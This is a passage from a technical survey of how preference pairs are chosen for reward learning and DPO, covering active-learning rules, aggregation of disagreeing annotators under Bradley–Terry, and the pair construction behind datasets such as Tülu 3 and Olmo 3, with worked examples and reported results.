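| Entropy | Those with a predicted win probability closest to one half |
| Largest predicted gap | Those with the largest predicted difference in reward |
| D-optimality | A batch that maximises the determinant of $\mathcal I$, using predicted probabilities |
| Past-aware D-optimality | The same, after adding the information from earlier labels |
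| Design-matrix determinant | A batch with varied feature differences, ignoring the predicted outcomes |
| Coreset | A small set that gives nearly the same fitted model as the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | A batch whose labels would tell the most about a Bayesian model's parameters |

The entropy rule would rank the first and third pairs in the earlier table equally, although the third is nearly a duplicate. The largest-gap rule would choose the second pair, whose outcome is almost certain. That choice can still help find very good responses or reveal that a confident prediction is wrong.

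Finding the best batch for a determinant rule would mean searching an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues approximate the search by starting with the whole pool, calculating how much the determinant would change if they slightly reduced the weight of each pair, one at a time, and keeping the pairs whose weights affect it most. For D-optimality, this ranks pairs by $p(1-p)\,z^\top\mathcal I^{-1}z$, with $\mathcal I$ calculated over the pool. If each response had its own reward, $z^\top\mathcal I^{-1}z$ would be the effective resistance between the two responses.

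For the main test, they used same-prompt pairs, with the same two datasets and three language models as in their cross-prompt experiment, and trained small neural networks on fixed representations of the text. They labelled pairs in batches of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000, retrained the network after each batch, and repeated the tests with five random seeds. Networks trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked the test responses more accurately and picked better ones than networks trained using the other methods, and their results varied less between runs.

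The labels came from a reward model that followed Bradley–Terry exactly, which suits a rule derived from Bradley–Terry. The text representations also stayed fixed, so a feature difference from one round meant the same thing in the next. Human labels may not follow Bradley–Terry, and the representations may change when training updates the whole network.

### Settling the order or measuring the margin

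Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimal rules can waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. A margin estimated as 3, give or take 2, is certainly positive, while one estimated as 0.3, give or take 0.5, could have either sign. A rule that looks only at the width of the interval would label the first pair. Their greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

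$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated margin}|,$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

To show how much this can save, they consider $d$ unrelated margins, one equal to a small number $\varepsilon$ and the rest equal to 1. Up to constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get every sign right, while the greedy rule needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 margins and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200. The greedy rule also improved efficiency in their experiments on real and artificial data.

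For training a policy, though, the size of each margin matters as well as the order. For example, suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$. If the true margin is 3 and the estimate is 1, the order is right but the policy falls 0.27 short of the optimum on the training objective. If the true margin is 0.3 and the estimate is −0.2, the order is wrong but the shortfall is only 0.03. The greedy rule would keep choosing the second pair for labelling, even though its error reduces the objective less.

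### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

Annotators differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a consistency $c$ for each topic, so that the chance of preferring the first response is $\sigma(c\,\Delta)$ when its reward is higher by $\Delta$. A label then contributes

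$$c^2\,p(1-p)\,z z^\top, \qquad p = \sigma(c\,\Delta),$$

to the Fisher information. Their method chooses the pair and the annotator together to maximise the determinant.

A less consistent annotator can be more informative when the margin is large. For a margin of 3, an annotator with a consistency of 1 provides 4.6 times as much information as one with a consistency of 2. The more consistent annotator would pick the better response 99.8% of the time, so you would learn almost nothing from their labels about the size of the margin. For a margin of 0.5, the more consistent annotator provides 3.3 times as much information as the other.

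Liu and colleagues tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, dividing annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. They trained each reward model on up to 5,000 labels and used it to pick one of the two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average human rating of the responses it picked:

| What the method chose actively | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
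| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Choosing both improved on random choice by 1.0 point with batches of 50 and 0.5 with batches of 100. Choosing only the pairs was worse than random choice at both batch sizes, even though it used the same determinant. Two earlier methods that also choose only pairs did no better than random choice with batches of 100, and one of them was about 3 points worse. The method also needs estimates of each group's consistency before it starts. Liu and colleagues obtained these from existing preference data, but a developer with no earlier labels would have to spend part of the budget on them.

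### Generating pairs from a changing policy

The methods so far choose from existing responses. When a developer alternates between labelling and training, the current policy can also generate new responses for each round. The simplest approach is to sample both responses in each pair from that policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that when pairs are sampled this way, DPO assigns the wrong weights to errors on different pairs.

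Let $\Delta^*$ be the true margin for a pair and $\hat\Delta$ the margin under DPO's current implicit reward. The pair's contribution to the DPO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$, the error in the predicted win probability. For the true training objective, the corresponding quantity is $\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$, the error in the margin. When the error is small,

$$\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta) \approx \sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta),$$

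where $\sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.045 at a margin of 3, so DPO corrects the same error much more slowly on a lopsided pair. To compensate, the developer can generate each pair more often in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}.$$

This makes the ratio of pairs with a margin of 3 to even pairs about 5.5 times what it would be under ordinary sampling.

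PILAF does this with two altered versions of the current policy $\pi$. If $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is the implicit reward, the optimistic version is proportional to $\pi e^{\hat r}$ and the conservative version to $\pi e^{-\hat r}$. The 2 in the formula corresponds to drawing both responses from $\pi$, and the exponential terms correspond to drawing one response from each altered version, in either order. With the right mixture of the two kinds of pair, and suitable weights on the prompts, the DPO gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

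The exact mixture is hard to calculate for a language model, so in practice PILAF uses each kind of pair half the time. It approximates the altered policies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If $h$ and $h_0$ are the scores that the current and reference models give each possible next token, the optimistic version uses $(1+\beta)h - \beta h_0$ and the conservative version uses $(1-\beta)h + \beta h_0$. Generation takes 1.5 times as much computation on average because half the pairs require running both models.

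Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using a Skywork reward model in place of annotators. In iterative DPO, the developer generates and labels a large set of pairs, trains on them, and repeats. PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling in the first round, when the current and reference policies are identical, so they compared methods in the second:

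| Sampling method | Reward | KL from reference | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. The reported saving of over 40% in labelling and computing costs is based on this training curve, not on a separate run with 40% fewer labels. Each pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate, so using 40% fewer pairs would reduce the computation for generation by only 10%. In online DPO, which generates and labels new pairs at every training step, PILAF again had the best score on the objective, −6.42 compared with −7.11 for ordinary sampling.

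Matching the gradient does not minimise the error from a limited number of labels. When rewards are nearly equal, the optimistic and conservative versions are almost the same as the current policy, so PILAF in effect draws both responses from the current policy. In the earlier example with eight responses, two of which had a probability of 45% each, this gives a policy-weighted sum of 2.08 after discarding pairs of identical responses. Equal weights also give 2.08, while the best design gives 1.22. But that design requires a list of all the possible responses, whereas PILAF only has to generate the responses it compares.

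Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, arrive at nearly the same mixture by studying how fast DPO converges. They assume a table with a separate parameter for each response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients, as if every step used unlimited labels. With uniform sampling, the largest error in any margin after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, meaning that each step multiplies the bound by a constant. With their mixed sampler, the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$. This is quadratic convergence, meaning that each step roughly squares the bound. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. They also prove that in some cases uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

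This result concerns the number of training steps, not the number of labels. For noisy gradients, the paper proves only that the mixed sampler reduces the typical error to at most 14 times the noise level, and it gives no matching lower limit for uniform sampling. Better sampling therefore can't remove the error that comes from having few labels.

Shi and colleagues also tested a practical version on language models. The table shows win rates against the reference model after three rounds, as judged by the reward model that provided the labels:

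| Sampling method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The mixed sampler beat ordinary DPO by 7.4 percentage points on the first dataset and 5.4 on the second, but most of this gain came from using the current policy to generate responses. The mixed sampler beat drawing both responses from the current policy by 2.4 points on the first dataset and 0.9 on the second. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

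### When random choice does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random selection in online DPO. Their active method first picks the prompts for which the current policy's responses are most varied (highest entropy), then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Both methods received the same number of labels. The table shows average win rates over three runs for harmlessness, measured against each model before DPO:

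| Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Random selection did better than active selection in five of the six rows. Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. There was little sign that active selection reduced the number of human labels needed, which would have justified the extra three minutes.

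Active selection did help when training was unstable. With an older and weaker reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on standard benchmarks under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. The losses under random selection varied greatly, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. A collapsed model can still have a high win rate. In one run with another reward model, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%.

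The result is strong evidence against this particular rule, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is the only active method they tested. Choosing the largest predicted gap favours pairs whose outcomes the model already predicts with confidence, and the Fisher information formula gives such pairs little weight. The experiment therefore does not show whether a D-optimal rule would beat random choice in online DPO. Oh and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, that random pairs are informative enough because the current policy already produces varied and relevant responses.

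Active selection has had problems since the early days of RLHF. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most, which made results worse on some tasks. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) studied active learning for translation, which uses no preference labels, in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*. They found that neither the informativeness nor the diversity of a small training set correlated with test performance. The order of the examples and their interaction with the model's earlier training mattered more.

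Shen and colleagues found the clearest gains from choosing among existing pairs, using small reward models trained on fixed features with simulated labels. PILAF's gains come from changing which responses the model generates. There is much less evidence that choosing among a policy's own responses helps when training changes the whole network.

### Uncertain estimates of uncertainty

Active rules depend on predictions from a model trained on few labels. Suppose the model predicts a 99% chance that one response wins, but the true chance is 60%. D-optimality then gives the pair about a twenty-fourth of the weight it would get at the true probability, so the developer may never collect the labels that would correct the mistake. Overfitting makes this more likely because it pushes predictions towards 0 and 1.

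The entropy rule can fail in the opposite way, because entropy is high both when the model lacks evidence and when people are evenly split. After 1,000 labels divided 500 to 500, a pair's predicted probability is still one half, so its entropy is as high as possible. But the standard error of its margin is only 0.06, so more labels on it would add little.

Methods that estimate the uncertainty in the reward model's parameters can distinguish these cases. Cercola and colleagues estimate it for only the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their language model. They treat these parameters as normally distributed around their fitted values, with less variance in directions where changing them would sharply worsen the fit. They draw one set of plausible rewards from this distribution and take the response with the highest reward. They choose its rival by combining two scores, one favouring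 strong responses and the other favouring responses whose chance of winning is most uncertain. In tests on a two-dimensional mathematical function, weighting the two scores equally required the fewest comparisons.

### Labelling in batches

Waiting for each label before choosing the next pair would leave most annotators idle, so developers have pairs labelled in batches. A batch of the highest-scoring pairs may contain many near-duplicates. D-optimality can avoid this because a new pair's effect on the Fisher information matrix depends on its predicted probability, not its eventual label. The developer can therefore update the matrix as soon as each pair is chosen, which lowers the scores of similar pairs before anyone labels the batch.

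Choosing comparisons in large batches may reduce accuracy only slightly, even when each batch is simply the highest-scoring combinations of pair and annotator. Liu and colleagues simulated this method with 1,000 labels and five features. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 raised the average error in the weights by 8% and cut the computing time from 1,001 seconds to 18. Shen and colleagues found that smaller batches improved results for the D-optimal rules but had no clear effect on the others. Their small networks took only a few minutes to retrain, so frequent updates were practical.

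### Bias from choosing pairs adaptively

Choosing comparisons based on earlier results can bias simple averages. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and the developer collects a second label only if A wins the first comparison. A's recorded win rate is 0% if it loses the first comparison and averages 75% if it wins, so the overall average is 37.5% instead of 50%.

Maximum likelihood handles adaptive selection better when the preference model is right. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates become normally distributed around the true weights as the number of labels grows. With limited labels, though, many standard confidence bounds require that the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels. Zhao and Jun's first algorithm, which comes with a guarantee, therefore collects a new label for every comparison chosen in its main rounds and fits the final reward model to those new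 labels alone. This takes roughly twice as many labels as the main rounds alone.

If the preference model is wrong, favouring some pairs changes the fitted reward even with unlimited labels. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability. The correction works only if every pair had some chance of selection, so it fails for a rule that always picks the highest-scoring pairs. Mixing in some random pairs makes the correction possible, although pairs with a very small chance of selection get very large weights and make the estimates noisy.

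The test data need random pairs too. The entropy rule chooses pairs in which either response is about equally likely to be preferred, so even a reward model with exactly correct rewards might predict only slightly more than half of their labels correctly.

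## If people disagree, does the choice of pairs change the answer?

When no single reward fits people's preferences, labels on different pairs lead to different rewards, however many labels the developer collects. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues show why by rewriting the Bradley–Terry training loss. If $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the share of labels that favour $y$ over $y'$, the loss for a reward $r$ is

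$$\mathcal L(r) = C + Z\,\mathbb E_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

$C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the reward. The KL term measures how far the predicted win probability is from the true one, and the average is over the comparison distribution $\tilde P$. If some reward makes every term zero, training finds it regardless of how the labels are divided among the compared pairs. If no reward does, the trained reward will have some errors, and they will be larger on pairs that annotators rarely compare.

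Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. The table shows the result of fitting one reward per response to unlimited labels. The labels that don't compare A with C are split evenly between the other two pairs. The last three columns give the trained policy with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$.

| Labels comparing A with C | Predicted chance that A beats C | A | B | C |
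|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 65% | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 10% | 80% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 0% | 94% | 76% | 19% | 5% |

The true chance that A beats C is 20% in every row. With equal comparisons, each response wins half the time overall, so all three get the same reward. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted margins of A over B and of B over C are both $\log 4$, which together put A 2.77 above C. Leaving out A against B would put B first, and leaving out B against C would put C first. In the last row, the predictions are exactly right for both compared pairs, so the developer would get no warning.

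### When a single reward fits

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if each response can be given a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that, for every compared pair, the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. The reward is then $\log h$. These odds must multiply to 1 around any loop in the comparison graph, but in the example they multiply to $4\times4\times4=64$, so the model doesn't fit. If the graph has no loops, the condition always holds. A typical preference dataset has only one pair per prompt, so without assumptions that link different prompts, we can't tell from it whether a single reward exists.

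They also prove that the condition holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions, one for winners and one for losers. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' distribution to its probability under the losers'. A developer can arrange this by having one model write good responses and another write bad ones. But the labels would then record which model wrote each response, so a good fit wouldn't show that people's preferences are free of cycles.

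The condition can fail even when the majority preferences form a consistent order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which A is truly better than B and B is better than C, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In one version, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward is 0.12 higher for B than for A, even though most annotators prefer A to either alternative. If the other two pairs split the remaining labels evenly, A comes first only when more than about 42% of the labels compare A with B.

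A reward model with too few features can also reverse a preference that everybody shares. Suppose length is the only feature, and everyone prefers a two-page answer to a one-page answer, but prefers either to a ten-page answer. If all three comparisons are equally common, the fitted weight on length is negative, so the model ranks the one-page answer above the two-page answer. The weight becomes positive only if at least about 90% of the labels compare the one-page and two-page answers.

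### How mixed groups produce cycles

Majority preferences can be circular even when every annotator is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. When the three majorities in a cycle like this are equal, they can't exceed two thirds, because no single ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences. The 80% cycle above must therefore have an additional cause, such as individuals using different standards for different pairs, or different groups of annotators labelling each pair.

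*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is and, in HH-RLHF, whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider at least three annotators who each rank all the responses. They prove that as the number of responses grows, the probability of a cycle in the majority preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by a majority, also approaches zero. With three annotators, this probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ responses, so four times as many responses make a winner about half as likely.

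The result for Condorcet winners assumes that the weights on the possible rankings stay within fixed bounds. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings, so even a ranking a thousand times as likely as any other would be rare. The assumption may suit matters of taste, but people often agree that certain responses are better than others.

Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that cycles are real but weak, at least between whole models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that any set of rewards would leave at least 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% on average, and would leave 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. But the best set of rewards lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and the evidence for cycles was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. These votes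 average over many prompts and users, so they don't show how common cycles are among responses to a single prompt.

### Ranking by average win rate

If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for preference learning with hidden context. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Zermelo's 1929 paper.

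At the best fit, changing one response's reward can't improve the likelihood, so that response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. Its predicted win rate against a fixed set of opponents rises with its reward, so ranking by reward is the same as ranking by average win rate. The argument works only if every response faces the same mix of opponents. In the last row of the first table, A and C each face only B, with A winning 80% of the time and C winning 20%.

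Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises mostly high-income students on college admissions. If mentioning the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to the others, its average benefit is 1.2. But a response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, so training discourages it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons. The Borda ranking does match that order if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response.

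Borda count also depends on which responses are in the pool. For example, we can add A′, a paraphrase of A that people like equally well, to the 80% cycle. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, C now has two opponents that it beats 80% of the time. Its average win rate rises to 60%, compared with 50% for A and A′ and 40% for B. C's fitted reward is 0.31 above A's, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward learning lacks clone robustness, meaning that near-duplicates can change the other responses' rewards. This matters in practice because language models often write the same answer in many ways. If a single reward fitted the preferences exactly, the paraphrase would make no difference.

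### How far average welfare can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much users can lose when a developer has only comparisons. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they like better. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. If each user labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

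$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

even with unlimited users. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\eta$ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Some loss is unavoidable because win probabilities level off as utility differences grow. A few people with strong preferences can therefore cancel out many with weak ones in the labels, while contributing much more to average utility.

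Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 5.5 for the same $\eta$, if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. If the two responses aren't drawn independently, it has no bound for a given $\eta$.

An example based on their proof shows how the choice of pairs causes this. Let $\eta=5$. For 97% of users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and both A and C are worth 0. B then beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, but A beats B 71% of the time. If almost all labels involve C, the fitted reward puts B above A. Suppose also that the reference policy's chance of giving C is so small that the KL limit rules C out, leaving the developer to choose between A and B. Always giving B has an average utility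 of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for always giving A.

This mistake happens only when the pair that matters, A against B, gets a tiny share of the labels. If it gets even 1% as many labels as each of the other pairs, the fitted reward puts A first. Sampling the compared responses from the reference policy is closer to common practice, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be in that case under a KL limit.

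### Does RLHF respect majorities?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) partly defend reward learning in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They point out that each pair in a real dataset usually has at most one label, so its recorded win rate is 0 or 1. Under this condition, they prove that reward learning gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner (the response that beats every other one head to head) if there is one. When annotators compare every pair once, ranking responses by average win rate is the same as ranking them by how many opponents they beat. This is the Copeland rule, which always picks a Condorcet winner if one exists.

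But with one label per pair, the majority label is just one annotator's choice. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, A wins both labels only 36% of the time when different people judge the two pairs. The guarantee applies to the labels in the dataset, which may not match what most people think.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority label. This would help in the same example, because A then beats both others and a reward can fit all three majority labels. But it treats a 51% preference like a unanimous one, so the fitted margins no longer reflect how divided people are. Majority voting would still discourage mentioning the Pell Grant, and it wouldn't resolve a cycle. If nobody compares A with C in the 80% cycle, it still puts A first.

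### Remedies for existing labels

A developer who can't choose new pairs can reweight the existing labels. In the row of the first table where 10% of labels compare A with C, counting each of those labels 4.5 times gives all three responses the same reward again. Like the corrective weights for adaptively chosen pairs, reweighting makes the estimate noisier and can't help if a pair has no labels. The developer also has to decide how much each pair should count, and weighting all pairs equally favors C when the pool includes a paraphrase of A.

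Halpern and colleagues describe a solution by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closest to it. Each pair's loss is then multiplied by both responses' weights. If A and its paraphrase split one share equally, the three original rewards become equal again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a regularised version is robust to near-duplicates if preferences change smoothly across the space. The result still depends on how the developer measures the distance between texts.

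Other methods avoid fitting a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. Without a KL penalty, it gives each response in the 80% cycle a third of the time, however the labels are divided among the pairs, as long as each pair has enough labels. In the 60% example, it always gives A. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, this method mixes at least three responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner, whereas RLHF without a penalty tends to give only one.

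Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for any sampling method that gives every pair some chance of being chosen. In theory, this makes it the strongest remedy for labels that someone else collected. In practice, the preference model must still predict the outcomes of unlabeled pairs. Near-duplicates can also change the mixture of responses, although exact copies can't.

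*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses the same kind of preference model differently. Starting from a response $x$, its method draws a new response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeating this step leads to a stable policy. When cycles are weak, the first step gives nearly the same policy as RLHF, with a reward equal to each response's average advantage over the reference policy's responses. The second step adds most of the effect of the cycles, and Nash learning behaves in nearly the same way. Because that average is taken over the reference policy's responses, the result doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair if the preference model is accurate.

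Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement instead. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible rewards. On HH-RLHF, they tested reward models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% versus 68.2%). The method does not require control over which pairs are compared. However, scoring by the low end suits safety better than matters of taste, where it would penalise any response that people disagree about.

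### Remedies that need control over the pairs

A developer who is still collecting labels can sample at least three responses per prompt and compare them in a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. These labels let the developer check for cycles and supply the missing comparisons that reweighting and Nash learning need.

Giving each annotator more than one pair also helps. If each annotator labels only one pair, an even split could mean that people are indifferent between the two responses or that they are divided into two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions on people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the different types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then choose openly between the highest average benefit and a result that leaves nobody badly off.

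If the system has information about its users, it can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap, using one comparison per user. Given enough data, their method achieves the same distortion bound for every group at once as Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows that response, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss.

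The method can compare two responses chosen uniformly at random, or one from the current policy with another chosen uniformly from the rest. With $m$ responses, the second approach reduces the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by a factor of $m/2$, which is four for eight responses. In a test with simulated comparisons based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group got about 93% of the benefit of its best single choice (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% (1.28) under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among responses to a typical prompt, and the method requires knowing the groups before training.

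## What do large preference datasets compare, and what has changing it done?

Early preference datasets for language models relied on human annotators. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each prompt's comparison graph links every pair of responses. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, also from 2022, people talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Meta's annotators for Llama 2, in 2023, also chose between two responses, which came from different versions of the model to make them less alike. The Anthropic and Meta graphs therefore consist mostly of isolated pairs.

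UltraFeedback, also from 2023, has four responses per prompt, drawn from a pool of models and scored by GPT-4. The scores order all six pairs, but developers usually train on only one pair per prompt. One common rule, described in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), is to pair the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar method for its Tülu 3 models, with stronger models writing the responses and GPT-4o scoring them. The scoring cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

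For its next generation of models, the institute partly stopped using a judge to choose the better response. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two datasets built largely from pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one, with no judge checking which is better.

| Dataset | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,000 | Highest score in a pool of strong models | A lower score from the same pool | GPT-4o |
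| Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 0.6B | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, first kind of pair | 259,922 in total | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 0.6B | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, second kind of pair | (included above) | Highest score in a mixed pool | Lowest score in the same pool | GPT-4.1 |

The Instruct dataset also includes 10,000 longer conversations, in which the two versions differ only in the last turn. For these and for ordinary chat, the developers dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because both the judge and the large model favoured long answers.

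These open recipes don't show how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now assign pairs to human annotators. The experiments below also use automatic labels, so they show which pairs help when a model judges them. People may find close pairs harder to judge, or notice different things.

### A better chosen response or a wider gap

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues changed the two sides of each pair separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. A Skywork reward model sorted five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts into tiers from best to worst. Pan and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on different combinations:

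| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Changing the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. But a better chosen response also widens the reward gap between the two responses if the rejected one stays the same, so a further test varied them separately. With the gap held at about 3.5 points, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. With the chosen responses held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the score only from 31.6 to 33.0.

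Much of this gain may come from imitating good answers. Continuing ordinary training on the best responses alone gave a score of 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO gave 37.6 when the current model generated the rejected responses during training. Pan and colleagues prove that, for a small $\beta$, this version of DPO follows nearly the same gradient as ordinary training on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty.

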